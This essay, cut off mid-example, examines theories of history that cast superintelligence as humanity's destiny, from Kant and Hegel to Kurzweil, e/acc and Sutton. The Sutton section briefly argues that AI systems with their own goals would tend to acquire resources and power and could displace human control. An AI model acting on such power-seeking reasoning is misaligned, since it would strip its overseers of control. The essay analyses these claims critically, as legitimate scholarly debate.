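# Superintelligence as the Destiny of Humanity, Capitalism or Modernity: Theories of History and Their Critics

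## What it means to say that history has a destination

Some writers hold that history has a direction and that it leads to superintelligent machines. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank in Washington, gave a compact version of this view in *Does History Have an "End"?* (2024). He describes the Enlightenment as the moment when human brains, which he treats as neural networks, became aware of their own situation. In his account, the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, Karl Marx and liberal capitalism were later episodes in reason's attempt to direct itself, and artificial intelligence comes next, as a way of moving reason and agency out of human heads and into the built world.

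Superintelligence, in this literature, means a machine intellect that far exceeds human ability in virtually all fields, a definition that follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom. IEEE's *Hyper intelligence* explains that the phrase "virtually all" excludes systems that win at a limited set of tasks, so a program that beats everyone at chess does not qualify. Theorists of history use this definition, which is older and much more demanding than the American government's current usage. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, and some agencies still write "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand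 causes confusion among federal agencies*.

Those who see superintelligence as history's destination disagree about which history leads there. Some say it is the history of life and humanity, in which evolution has been producing larger and more capable units since the first cells, and machine intelligence continues the series. Others say it is the history of capital, in which the drive to turn money into more money replaces human labour and judgement with machines. Still others say it is the history of modernity, in which states and large organisations have spent centuries making the world easier to record, calculate and command, and superintelligence would complete that process.

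Each of these is a grand theory of history, which tries to explain the course of history as a whole and establish where it leads. Philosophers call the genre substantive or, more critically, speculative philosophy of history. An argument that industry was bound to come, and that something else must follow it, belongs to the genre, unlike a historian's inquiry into why Britain industrialised before China. Kuukkanen allows in *Philosophy of History and Historiography*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the genre may differ only in degree from very large-scale history writing. Academic philosophers largely dropped it after the Second World War, when Karl Popper, among others, tied it to totalitarianism. It has had a modest revival since Francis Fukuyama argued around 1990 that liberal democracy was the final form of government, and Kuukkanen counts AI among the developments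 that have recently pushed some theorists back toward it.

### Five claims behind one word

"Destination" can mean at least five different things. The spread of writing illustrates them well because nobody has much at stake in it.

1. A trend: more people write, in more places, than did a thousand years ago. The change has gone one way so far and may stop when its conditions change.
2. An attractor: societies that start from different places and take different paths tend to end up with writing.
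3. Inevitability: writing would have come whatever anyone did.
4. Teleology: writing spread because history was moving toward it, or toward some further end that needed it.
5. Eschatology: once everyone can write, the human story reaches its fulfilment, and nothing essential remains to happen.

You can establish a trend by counting, but a trend can reverse. Palace scribes in Bronze Age Greece wrote in a script called Linear B. After the palaces fell around 1200 BC, mainland Greeks went without writing for about four centuries.

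Evidence for an attractor is harder to get, because it requires several independent cases. Writing is a fairly good example. People in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica invented it with no contact between them, and most scholars think the Chinese did too. They converged on it because a state that taxes and trades needs records that outlast anyone's memory. Such states don't always develop writing, though, since the Inca ran an empire of millions using knotted cords. The alphabet is a much weaker example, even though it now dominates most of the world, because nearly all alphabets descend from one Semitic script of the second millennium BC. Its spread is an impressive trend, but it happened through copying, so it gives very little reason to think that people starting afresh would invent an alphabet again.

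Hammond quotes the philosopher Joseph Heath, who makes an attractor claim about institutions. Heath argues that nearly every society has come to accept a market economy and a bureaucratic state over the past century, and that cultures that cannot work with the two are slowly dying out. He thinks every society, including Western ones, is adapting to what capitalism and bureaucracy require, so he denies that the change is Westernisation. He may be right, but armies, loans and trade connect all the societies he describes, so it is hard to tell adaptation from copying or coercion.

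A society may never reach an attractor, for example because a plague empties the cities first or a ruler forbids the scribes to teach. Calling an outcome inevitable means denying that any such event could have prevented it, and people who make this claim usually add conditions. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, did so in *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795, also translated as *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind*). He wrote that progress may go faster or slower but "can never be retrograde", at least while the Earth keeps its place in the universe and no general upheaval destroys the conditions of human life. These exceptions are sensible, but the claim is still very strong because they include no human power that could reverse progress.

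Inevitability is also easy to confuse with a confident forecast of what people will choose. Someone who says that a firm will certainly build a machine because the money is good is predicting the firm's choice, which leaves open whether the firm, or someone with authority over it, could decide otherwise.

Teleology is a different kind of claim, about explanation. A scribe who presses marks into clay to keep track of barley has a purpose, which we can recognize without a philosophy of history. A teleologist explains the scribe's work by a later result that the scribe never had in mind, for example by saying that the marks were made so that science could one day exist. Teleology and inevitability don't imply each other. The sun will inevitably run out of fuel, but that is not its purpose. If anything in nature has a purpose, an acorn's is to become an oak, but this outcome is not inevitable,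 since nearly all acorns fail.

Hardly anyone believes that writing leads history to a final state, though Condorcet came fairly close. He thought the alphabet had "secured for ever the progress of the human race", and he looked forward to a time when knowledge, liberty and virtue would become inseparable. He expected that triumph to last, but he set no limit to improvement after it, so his history has no final state.

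Writers slide from one of these claims to another, usually by documenting a trend and then asserting a destiny they have not shown. Hammond is more careful than most. He writes that history has an "end" only because people can reason about the future and then build it, not because it is teleological "in some fundamental sense". The purposes therefore belong to people rather than to history, and there is nothing mysterious about them. Yet he closes with history on a "haphazard march toward the Kingdom of Ends", Immanuel Kant's name for a community whose members never treat one another merely as means. His argument supports "haphazard", but he would need to show much more to justify "march toward".

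### Kant, Condorcet, Hegel

Kant set the pattern in a short 1784 essay, *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*. He observed that people have no common plan and that much of what they do comes from vanity and malice. But marriages also depend on free choices, and their yearly numbers in large countries are as regular as the weather is in the long run. Kant thought history might likewise have an order that nobody intends. He proposed to read it as the working out of a secret plan of Nature, whose goal is a just constitution within states and a lawful peace between them, because human capacities can develop fully only under those conditions.

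Kant's essay is more than a pious hope because it describes how this could happen without anyone wanting it. He called the driving force "unsocial sociability". People need company but also want everything their own way, so they meet resistance from others who want the same. This resistance rouses them from laziness, and ambition and greed push them to develop talents they would have left unused in a contented life. The same rivalry threatens to break society up, which forces people to accept laws. Kant compared them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. He argued that states follow the same pattern, as war, armament and debt exhaust them until they accept a league of nations.

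Kant was cautious about how much of this he claimed to know. He wrote that nature reveals "something, but very little" of the path, and he worried that a history written to such a plan could only be a romance. He thought a complete solution impossible, because whoever governs human beings is another human being who needs governing. In Kant's teleology, then, people may approach the goal but never quite reach it. He allowed that philosophy could have its own belief in a millennium, an unusual one in that holding it might help, from afar, to bring the millennium about.

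Condorcet wrote a decade later, in hiding from an arrest warrant, and was much less guarded. He divided the past into nine epochs and added a tenth for the future. In his account, the accumulation of knowledge drives history. Herding and farming produce a surplus, the surplus gives some people leisure to observe and experiment, and writing lets them pass on what they find. So some of his epochs end with a new technique of communication, the third with the alphabet and the seventh with printing. No single people had left a record of all the early stages, so Condorcet proposed to select facts from different nations and combine them into "the supposed history of a single people". No actual society need ever have passed through the resulting stages in that order.

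Hegel places the plan inside history itself in his lectures, published after his death as *Philosophy of History* (1837). He argues that reason governs the world, and that history is the process by which Spirit, roughly mind as it exists in peoples and their institutions, comes to know that it is free. In his account, the ancient East knew that one person, the despot, is free. The Greeks and Romans knew that some people are free, and kept slaves. The Germanic peoples learned through Christianity that everyone is free, but then needed centuries to work that knowledge into law and government. Hegel asserts, without Kant's hesitation, that world history has been aiming at freedom all along, and he calls Europe "absolutely the end of History".

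What Hegel meant by "the end of history" is disputed. McGowan (2017), in *Learning to Love the End of History*, considers the lectures Hegel's least representative work and takes the end of history to be the discovery, made with Christianity, that even God does not escape contradiction. But the simpler reading, that history ends in a final form of society, has long been held, and Fukuyama's thesis is a version of it.

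Marx kept the sequence of stages but changed what drives it. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), he rejected explanations based on the "general development of the human mind" and argued that society's productive forces drive the sequence instead.

### Four tests

We should first ask whether a grand theory of history, including one that ends in superintelligence, has a mechanism, meaning a process that works at particular times and places on people who know nothing of the destination. Kant's theory has one, which is rivalry between people. Hegel says that human passions supply all the motion in history, but his reason for thinking that they add up to freedom, rather than to something else or to nothing, comes from his philosophical system. The philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, which Kuukkanen applies to historical explanation, provides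 a useful check. It requires a causal explanation to let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Kant can answer at least one such question. Without rivalry, he says, people would live as peaceful shepherds and never develop their talents.

A theory should also be open to refutation, so its author should be able to say what would count against it. The philosopher Patrick Gardiner charged speculative theories of history with relying on vague and tautological hypotheses, and the classic theories contain examples. Condorcet held that the alphabet had secured progress for ever, but his sixth epoch, from the fall of Rome to about the time of the crusades, is a decline in which the human mind falls rapidly from the height it had reached. He treats this as an interruption that carried the seeds of later liberty. He may be right, but if several centuries of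 declining learning do not count against a law of progress, it is hard to see what could. Hegel is more open about the difficulty. He told his students that the claim that reason rules the world is only a hypothesis as far as history goes, but that philosophy has already proved it. In that case no historical evidence could overturn it. Fukuyama's critics face a similar problem when they point to the rise of authoritarian China or the failure of nation-building in Afghanistan, since a defender can always call these temporary setbacks.

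A theory of history also needs to be tested on cases its author did not start from. A theory drawn from European history will naturally fit European history, and it is better supported if it also fits China or the Inca, or explains why it does not. Kant's guiding thread runs from Greece to Rome to the Europe of his own day, with other peoples added as episodes, and he expected Europe to end up giving laws to everyone else. Hegel avoided the test by deciding which places counted as history, which let him exclude any counterexample. Relying on missionaries' and travellers' tales, and with open contempt for the people they described, he declared that Africa south of the Sahara is "no historical part of the World". He excluded Siberia as well.

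The last test is whether the author separates what will happen from what is good. Someone can expect superintelligence and dread it, or think it would be wonderful and doubt that it will ever arrive. Theories of history tend to fuse the two questions, because a destination sounds like a place we should want to reach. Kant was at least uneasy about this, and found it strange that earlier generations should labour on a building that only the last will live in. Hegel called his own project a justification of the ways of God, which can lead to tolerating injustice, as his remarks on slavery show. He said that slavery is unjust in itself, because the essence of humanity is freedom, but that people must first mature into freedom. He considered slavery within a state "a phase of education", so he thought it wiser to abolish it gradually than at once.

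## The view that evolution leads from life to machine intelligence

People who see superintelligence as the outcome of evolution usually believe that evolution tends to produce more capable minds over long periods, and that technology is the same process running on faster materials. Someone could accept either belief without the other, and much of the dispute is about whether the two are connected.

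### A new kingdom of life

The idea is almost as old as Darwinism. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had got hold of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he reached the colony. Butler proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. In his account, watches had evolved from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and clocks might one day become extinct, as the dinosaurs had.

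Butler argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, because people keep, copy and improve the machines that serve them. The machines don't need to want anything. He concluded that we are "creating our own successors", who would keep us much as we keep horses and dogs, and would treat us kindly because they would depend on us for feeding, repair and reproduction. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. Much of this is a joke, and Butler reworked it in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), but later writers have made the same argument seriously.

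Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought the process had a final destination. In an essay that *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere* (Vidal, 2021) dates to 1947, he argued that life had always spread outward like a fan, with each branch splitting into more branches, until human beings reversed the pattern. In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he attributed the reversal to reflection, because animals know things but only humans know that they know. He thought that reflective creatures communicate, so their branches fold back together and form a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the Earth.

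Teilhard gave machines a large part in this process. He thought that all the machines on Earth were coming to form a single network, and he singled out electronic computers, then very new, because they speed up thought. He even welcomed unemployment, since people freed from manual work by machines could turn to research. He attributed the whole process to a law that consciousness rises with complexity. He expected it to end, perhaps several million years from now, in a focal point of shared reflection, which he elsewhere called Omega and linked with God. In his account, though, machines are organs of a collective humanity and do not replace it.

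### Culture without genes

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected evolution to reach machine intelligence much sooner. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children*, starts with genes, which store the results of three billion years of selection. Brains that learn adapt faster, because they can try something new without growing a new body. Language lets people pass on what they learn. Machines as intelligent as people would then let culture continue without genes. Moravec thought of these machines as our children because they would inherit our culture, and in *Mind Children* he foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He was cheerful about this, partly because he hoped that people could move their minds into machines and join in.

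Moravec also estimated when the hardware would be ready. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec compromised on a factor of 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions a second, and he expected personal computers to reach this in about forty years. The forecast was good, if anything too cautious, since consumer graphics cards reached roughly that speed around 2017.

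Moravec's parallel with animal evolution was less accurate. In *The Universal Robot*, he compared the best robots of his day to simple invertebrates and expected machines with reptile-like senses and movement to follow. But programs that could write essays and prove theorems arrived before any robot that could reliably clean an unfamiliar bathroom, so if technology repeats the path of evolution, it does so in a different order.

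Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, began the story before life and extended it beyond machine intelligence. In 2005 he divided the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. In his account, each epoch's way of processing information gives rise to the next, as DNA led to brains and brains led to computers. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so he thinks the resulting civilisation will still be human.

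James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis that life helps keep the Earth habitable, reached a similar view by reasoning about climate. In *Novacene* (2019), he expected electronic beings to design themselves by a fast form of selection and to think some 10,000 times faster than we do. He thought they would keep organic life going because they too would need a cool planet, and plants and microbes help to cool it. Butler had also based his hopes on the machines' dependence. Both arguments hold only while that dependence lasts, which for Lovelock's beings would be until they found another way to cool the Earth or learned to live somewhere else.

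### How progress could speed itself up

Kurzweil has the most explicit mechanism of the group. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that each generation of tools helps people make the next one faster. His simplest model has two parts. The computing power that a dollar buys is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and this knowledge in turn grows in proportion to computing power. Together they give

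dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀e^(kt).

This is exponential growth, so the doubling time is constant. If k is 2 percent a year, W doubles about every 35 years for as long as the equation holds, and it never becomes infinite.

Now suppose that growth rises faster than the level itself, for instance with its square:

dW/dt = kW², so W = W₀/(1 − kW₀t).

With W₀ = 1 and k = 0.02, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Any power of W greater than one gives the same kind of result, with a different date. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation has to fail before that date.

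Kurzweil's full model lies between these two. He adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes W the exponential of an exponential. (His printed formula grows more slowly, but that is a mistake, and his assumptions give the faster curve.) Doubling times then keep shrinking, but W is finite at every date. He acknowledges that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". His Singularity is the time when change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow, and the mathematics does not determine that date.

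The obvious objection is that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does when rabbits reach a new continent. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but he says a new one then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. He counts five such technologies in computing since the 1890s. This is decent evidence for a trend but weaker evidence for a law, because his equations don't guarantee that a sixth technology will be ready when the fifth levels off.

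Kurzweil's curve does at least yield predictions that can be tested. He forecast that by about 2023 a thousand dollars would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's top consumer graphics card at the time cost about $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, several hundred times fewer per dollar than he forecast. Counting its lowest-precision arithmetic reduces the gap to a factor of about ten. His 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 seemed eccentric then but looks much better now. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, calls his law "a doctrine of faith". Her remarks on what AI cannot do quickly became outdated, but she is right that confidence in a trend does not make it inevitable.

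Critics have also charged Kurzweil with choosing his milestones after the fact. To show that the acceleration goes back to the origin of life, he plots the gaps between major events, which shrink steadily toward the present. But he counts the World Wide Web as a paradigm shift while giving whole ages of microbial evolution only an entry or two. We know far more about recent events and care more about them, so almost any list will have more entries close to the date it was written. Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists that other people had drawn up, including one from Encyclopaedia Britannica and one from the astronomer Carl Sagan. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but the bias remains because all the compilers were looking back from the same century. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, pointed out in 2006 that such a chart would have shown a singularity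 just ahead whenever anyone drew it.

### The argument from heat

Some people look to physics for a firmer basis than a curve. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". Accelerationists in general hold that people should intensify the technological change that capitalism drives, or that this change will intensify no matter what people do. Verdon and his co-founders tied this idea to the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studied how matter behaves when an outside source continually supplies it with energy.

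England started from a result that the chemist Gavin Crooks had proved in the late 1990s. For matter in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature T,

probability of a change ÷ probability of its exact reversal = e^(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat released along the way and k is now Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A change that releases 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as the same change run backwards. So changes that give off a lot of heat tend to stick. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2013), England used this to work out the least heat that anything must release in order to copy itself at a given speed, and he estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum. He later suggested that matter under a steady drive may drift into arrangements that look well adapted to absorbing energy from that source,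 because it got there through changes that are hard to undo. Some simulated chemical systems do behave like this.

The founders of e/acc treat life, intelligence and markets as successively better ways of capturing usable energy. They infer that physics makes bigger and smarter civilisations more likely, and they speak of following the "will of the universe".

Jeremy England's physics doesn't support this view. His equation compares the likelihood of a change with that of its reversal, not the likelihoods of two different futures, which also depend on the obstacles in the way of each. A system that absorbed a lot of energy in the past also doesn't have to be good at absorbing it now. For example, a singer can shatter a wine glass because the glass resonates with the note, but the shards no longer resonate with it. And if the goal were to turn sunlight into heat, minds would hardly be needed,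 since the lifeless Moon absorbs nearly 90 percent of the sunlight that reaches it and the Earth only about 70 percent.

A better argument starts from the mathematician Alfred Lotka's 1922 proposal that natural selection favours organisms that capture more energy, as long as there is unused energy to capture. Intelligence can help with this, as our use of coal and oil shows. But in this argument competition drives the change, and thermodynamics only limits what the competitors can do. We would still need to know whether competition generally favours intelligence.

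### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training by reward), thinks that it does. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, reported a talk in which Sutton said that machines would succeed us as the main force behind progress, and that we could probably arrange a comfortable retirement. Sutton gave the argument in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*:

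1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Patel accepted all four steps but wanted to know much more about what kind of succession it would be.

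The argument is short and does not assume a cosmic purpose. The first premise rules out a collective decision to stop. It is true today, but the outcome is "inevitable" only if it stays true. The second premise is stronger than Sutton needs, because engineers have already built very capable systems without a good theory of why they work. If anything, this supports his prediction, but it fits poorly with his larger story, in which the universe is passing from things that replicate to things that someone designs. He describes replicators as things we can copy without understanding them, which is also a fair description of large language models. Sutton might answer that such models are only part of the way to intelligence, since he puts them at roughly a quarter of it in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

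The fourth premise is the weakest. The best evidence for it is that humans dominate other animals, but natural selection also made humans want food, status and territory. The cleverest people don't usually run things, and many work for someone less clever. A machine could outperform everyone at everything while its owner kept the proceeds.

Two further arguments could fill the gap. One is that resources help with almost any goal, so a system with its own goals would tend to acquire resources. The other is that firms and armies that wait for human approval will lose to rivals that don't, so people will gradually hand over control. I think both are plausible, but calling the outcome "inevitable" hides how much they depend on how people build these systems and what they allow the systems to do.

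The conclusion also covers a future in which augmented humans end up in charge, which many people would call survival. Even so, Sutton, in *The future of AI*, describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He also urges us to embrace it, which is a separate claim.

### Merger instead of replacement

The most recent versions of the evolutionary view mostly drop the idea of a successor. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that life has been computational from the start, and that its big advances come when separate things join. The standard example is the complex cell, which arose when one microbe began living inside another. He sees people and AI as entering a partnership of this kind.

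Agüera y Arcas (2025) described his most striking evidence, an experiment, in a talk on *What is Intelligence?*. His team filled 8,192 short tapes with random bytes, 64 to a tape. Only one in every 32 possible byte values was an instruction in a very simple programming language. The computer picked two tapes at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program, separated the tapes and put them back. For a long time, runs averaged only about two operations. Then, after around six million runs in one trial, programs that copied themselves suddenly took over. An average run then took thousands of operations, and one program had some 5,000 copies.

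Nobody wrote those programs or rewarded them for copying, so the experiment is a good demonstration that replicators can arise from noise, although the language made this easier because it could copy a byte in a single instruction. Agüera y Arcas also says that the mathematician John von Neumann proved that nothing can reproduce without universal computation, the ability to run any program. Von Neumann showed that a universal machine could reproduce, not that only a universal machine could, and in 1984 Christopher Langton built much simpler patterns that copy themselves without universal computation. The experiment is relevant to how evolution starts, but its replicators are far from being minds, and it provides little evidence about where evolution leads.

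The American futurist John Smart (2026) distinguishes evolution, which is creative and unpredictable, from development, which follows a predictable course, as an embryo does. He guesses that about 95 percent of what happens in any healthy complex system is unpredictable and 5 percent is development. The developmental part includes a sequence of networks, from genetic to cellular, multicellular, neural, cultural, and now self-improving AI. Each is much faster than the one before, and the older ones survive beneath it. He is sure that the same thing happens on Earth-like planets everywhere. Smart thinks we are domesticating machines, because developers retire the AI systems that don't cooperate. Butler described the same mechanism but thought it would lead to machines domesticating us.

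The weak point is the comparison with an embryo, which develops predictably because selection kept the instructions that worked over many generations of its ancestors. Life on Earth has developed only once, as far as anyone knows, and has no ancestors from which to inherit such instructions. Smart has speculated elsewhere that whole universes reproduce and inherit, which would supply the missing ancestors, but there is no evidence for this. Without such evidence, calling the sequence "development" assumes the point in dispute.

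### Does evolution have a main line?

The British biologist Peter Medawar, who had just shared a Nobel Prize, made the classic attack on the idea of a main line of evolution in his 1961 review of Teilhard's best-known book, *The Phenomenon of Man*. The review was unusually rude, and the theologian Charles Raven, who defended Teilhard, seems to have been deeply offended by it, judging from a review of Raven's book *Teilhard de Chardin: Scientist and Seer*.

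Medawar insulted Teilhard, but he also made serious objections. He complained that Teilhard used words such as "energy" as metaphors while still relying on their scientific authority. He also pointed out that Teilhard selected his evidence. Teilhard found a trend toward bigger brains in every line of evolution, Medawar wrote, "except only in those in which it does not occur". Teilhard discounted plants, had difficulty with insects, and so relied on primates. Medawar granted that evolution often produces more complicated genetic instructions, but he denied that there was any evidence for a "privileged axis". He also thought it a mistake to treat genetic evolution and cultural change as two episodes of one process. Moravec and Kurzweil later built on the idea that they are one process.

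Stephen Jay Gould, an American palaeontologist, accepted that the most complex organisms have become more complex since life began, but argued in *Full House* (1996) that no drive toward complexity is needed to explain this. Life had to start near the minimum, since nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live on its own. From there, lineages could only wander toward greater complexity. Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering at random between a wall and a gutter. He can't go through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter without aiming for it.

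If many lineages start at the wall of minimum complexity and take 10,000 steps, each equally likely to go up or down, they end up about 80 steps away on average. Around one in twenty gets beyond 200, but lineages are still most concentrated next to the wall. Gould thought life looked like this, with bacteria as its most common form throughout its history. A real drive toward complexity should show up when we compare ancestors with their descendants, but he cited studies of mammal backbones and of the shells of ammonites (extinct relatives of squid) that found no such bias. Many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors.

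Gould's argument is very good against the claim that evolution has a drive toward complexity, but less good against a forecast that complexity will arise. With enough lineages and enough time, random wandering will quite reliably produce something complex, though this doesn't mean it will be intelligent.

Gould believed that if the history of life were replayed from an early point, nothing like humans would appear. Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist whose early work on the Burgess Shale fossils Gould had celebrated, disagreed. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that evolution repeatedly produces similar traits. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, ants and termites each took up farming fungus, and crows, dolphins and apes became intelligent along different routes. He concluded that something like us was more or less bound to evolve on a suitable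 planet, though he suspected that such planets are rare.

Convergent evolution is the right kind of evidence for an attractor, because it supplies independent cases. The evidence is strong for eyes and fairly strong for animal cleverness, even if distant relatives share some of the genes involved. It is weak for the kind of intelligence that builds machines, which has appeared only once. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver has stressed that Australia, South America and Madagascar were more or less cut off for tens of millions of years, and none of them produced it. Conway Morris can point out that, until perhaps two million years ago, dolphins had larger brains for their size than our ancestors did. But dolphins have had those brains for a long time without building anything, and it is hard to see how an animal that lives in water would start a fire.

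Gould's view of technology supports the belief in machine succession more than Conway Morris's does. He thought that cultural change, unlike biological evolution, has a direction, because people directly pass on what they learn and separate traditions can combine. If he was right, technological progress could continue to superintelligence. But its direction would come from the way people learn from one another, so the previous four billion years of biological evolution would be poor evidence for it.

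## The view that humanity is becoming a single organism

Gould thought cultural change has a direction because people learn from one another. If he was right, that change might lead to something other than a successor species. People, and perhaps their machines, might come to depend on each other so heavily that they form one larger living thing, a superorganism. Biologists use the word for insect colonies. According to *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler first proposed the concept for ant colonies, comparing the queen to an egg and the castes of workers to the tissues of a body.

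When people call humanity a superorganism, they may mean one of three things. Some are drawing an analogy between society and a body. Others are making a functional claim, that the world increasingly takes in information and responds to it as one system. The boldest claim is the Darwinian one that natural selection is starting to act on groups of people as wholes, as it acts on whole animals and not just on their cells. The internet is decent evidence for the functional claim but has almost no bearing on the Darwinian one.

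### Society as a body, the world as a brain

Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", developed the analogy at length, starting with his essay *The Social Organism* (1860). He compared railways to blood vessels, money to blood corpuscles and telegraph wires to nerves, and noted that the wires ran beside the railways as nerves run beside arteries. He also saw that the comparison failed for feeling, which is concentrated in an animal's brain, while in a society only the members can feel anything. Spencer concluded that society exists for its members' benefit, not the other way round.

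This suited Spencer, who wanted the state to do very little. But the biologist Thomas Huxley pointed out in 1871 that a brain controls the other organs, so the analogy would justify a far more powerful government than Spencer could accept. The analogy can't settle which of them was right about government. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) recounts how it later fell into disrepute. Biologists have revived it in the past two decades.

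Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, has made perhaps the fullest functional claim. He argues that people and computers are forming a "global brain", a more technical version of Teilhard's noosphere. In the mid-1990s he and his colleague Johan Bollen tested a small part of the idea. They put 150 common English nouns on a website, linked them at random, and asked visitors to keep clicking whichever linked word seemed most closely related. The site strengthened the links that visitors used. When visitors went from one word to a second and then to a third, it also strengthened a direct link from the first to the third. Sensible associations that nobody had designed replaced the random ones.

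In *Return to Eden?* (2015), Heylighen argued that superintelligence would emerge from such a network of people and machines, not as a self-contained AI. He expected it to come close to omniscience, omnipotence and even benevolence. The word experiment doesn't support that prediction, because the site only learned associations that its visitors already had. Large language models have since done something similar on a vast scale by learning from text that millions of people wrote. But a company can run such a model in its own data centres and decide who may use it, so pooling people's knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will share control of the result.

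In *Nonzero* (2000), the American journalist Robert Wright used game theory to explain growing integration. Players in a non-zero-sum game can gain or lose together, whereas in a zero-sum game one player's gain is another's loss. Wright's examples include the Shoshone of the American Great Basin, whose families mostly foraged separately but joined forces to hunt rabbits with nets too large for one family to handle. If two families would catch three rabbits each on their own but twenty together, cooperation gives them fourteen extra rabbits, and both have a reason to work out rules for sharing them.

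Wright argued that better transport and communication keep creating opportunities like this among more people, and that societies which exploit them tend to outcompete those that don't. He thought the likely outcome was some form of world governance, though catastrophe could prevent it. This explains well why cooperation often spreads, but it is a weaker argument for a superorganism. People can cooperate without merging, as the Shoshone families did when they hunted together and then went their separate ways.

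The Covid-19 pandemic illustrates both how integrated the world is in sharing information and how far it is from acting as a single organism. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and within days researchers in America and Germany were designing vaccines from it. The vaccines were in use by December. But national governments bought most of the early doses for their own people, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one.

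A system that acted as a single unit might still not have a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes parts that reliably contribute to a joint result from parts that maintain and revise a shared understanding. A driver may depend on a navigation app, but the app can remain an external aid. Shi thinks nobody has shown that people and AI share an understanding in the stronger sense. Shi also notes that a collective can become a unit of selection without becoming a mind, so the Darwinian claim needs separate evidence.

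### How separate organisms become one

The Darwinian claim starts from a well-established part of biology. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of "major transitions" in evolution. In several of them, units that had reproduced independently became parts of a larger individual and could no longer reproduce outside it.

One example that Agüera y Arcas cites is the merger that produced the eukaryotic cell, the complex kind that makes up animals and plants. Perhaps two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another cell. Its descendants are our mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' usable energy. They have lost most of their genes or passed them to the nucleus, and human mitochondria retain only 37. Neither the mitochondria nor the host cell can now live alone, and a dividing cell passes on both.

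Animals arose differently, from cells that stayed together after dividing. An animal usually grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells are genetically almost identical. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the egg or sperm cells carry the same genes, so selection can favour skin cells that serve the whole body. Cancer happens when some cells multiply at the body's expense.

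The biologist David Queller distinguishes fraternal transitions, in which relatives unite (as cells do in animals), from egalitarian ones, in which partners of different kinds unite (as in the eukaryotic cell). Relatives have less reason to compete, but their group needs some way to reproduce as a whole. Partners of different kinds can each reproduce already, but either may exploit the other unless something ties their reproduction together.

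In both cases, selection can shape the larger unit only if there is a population of such units that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, Germany, describes an experiment in which his colleagues imposed these conditions from outside. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which were otherwise the same strain and looked yellow when mixed. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities whose colour was closest to an even mix, used each to start two new communities, and discarded the rest.

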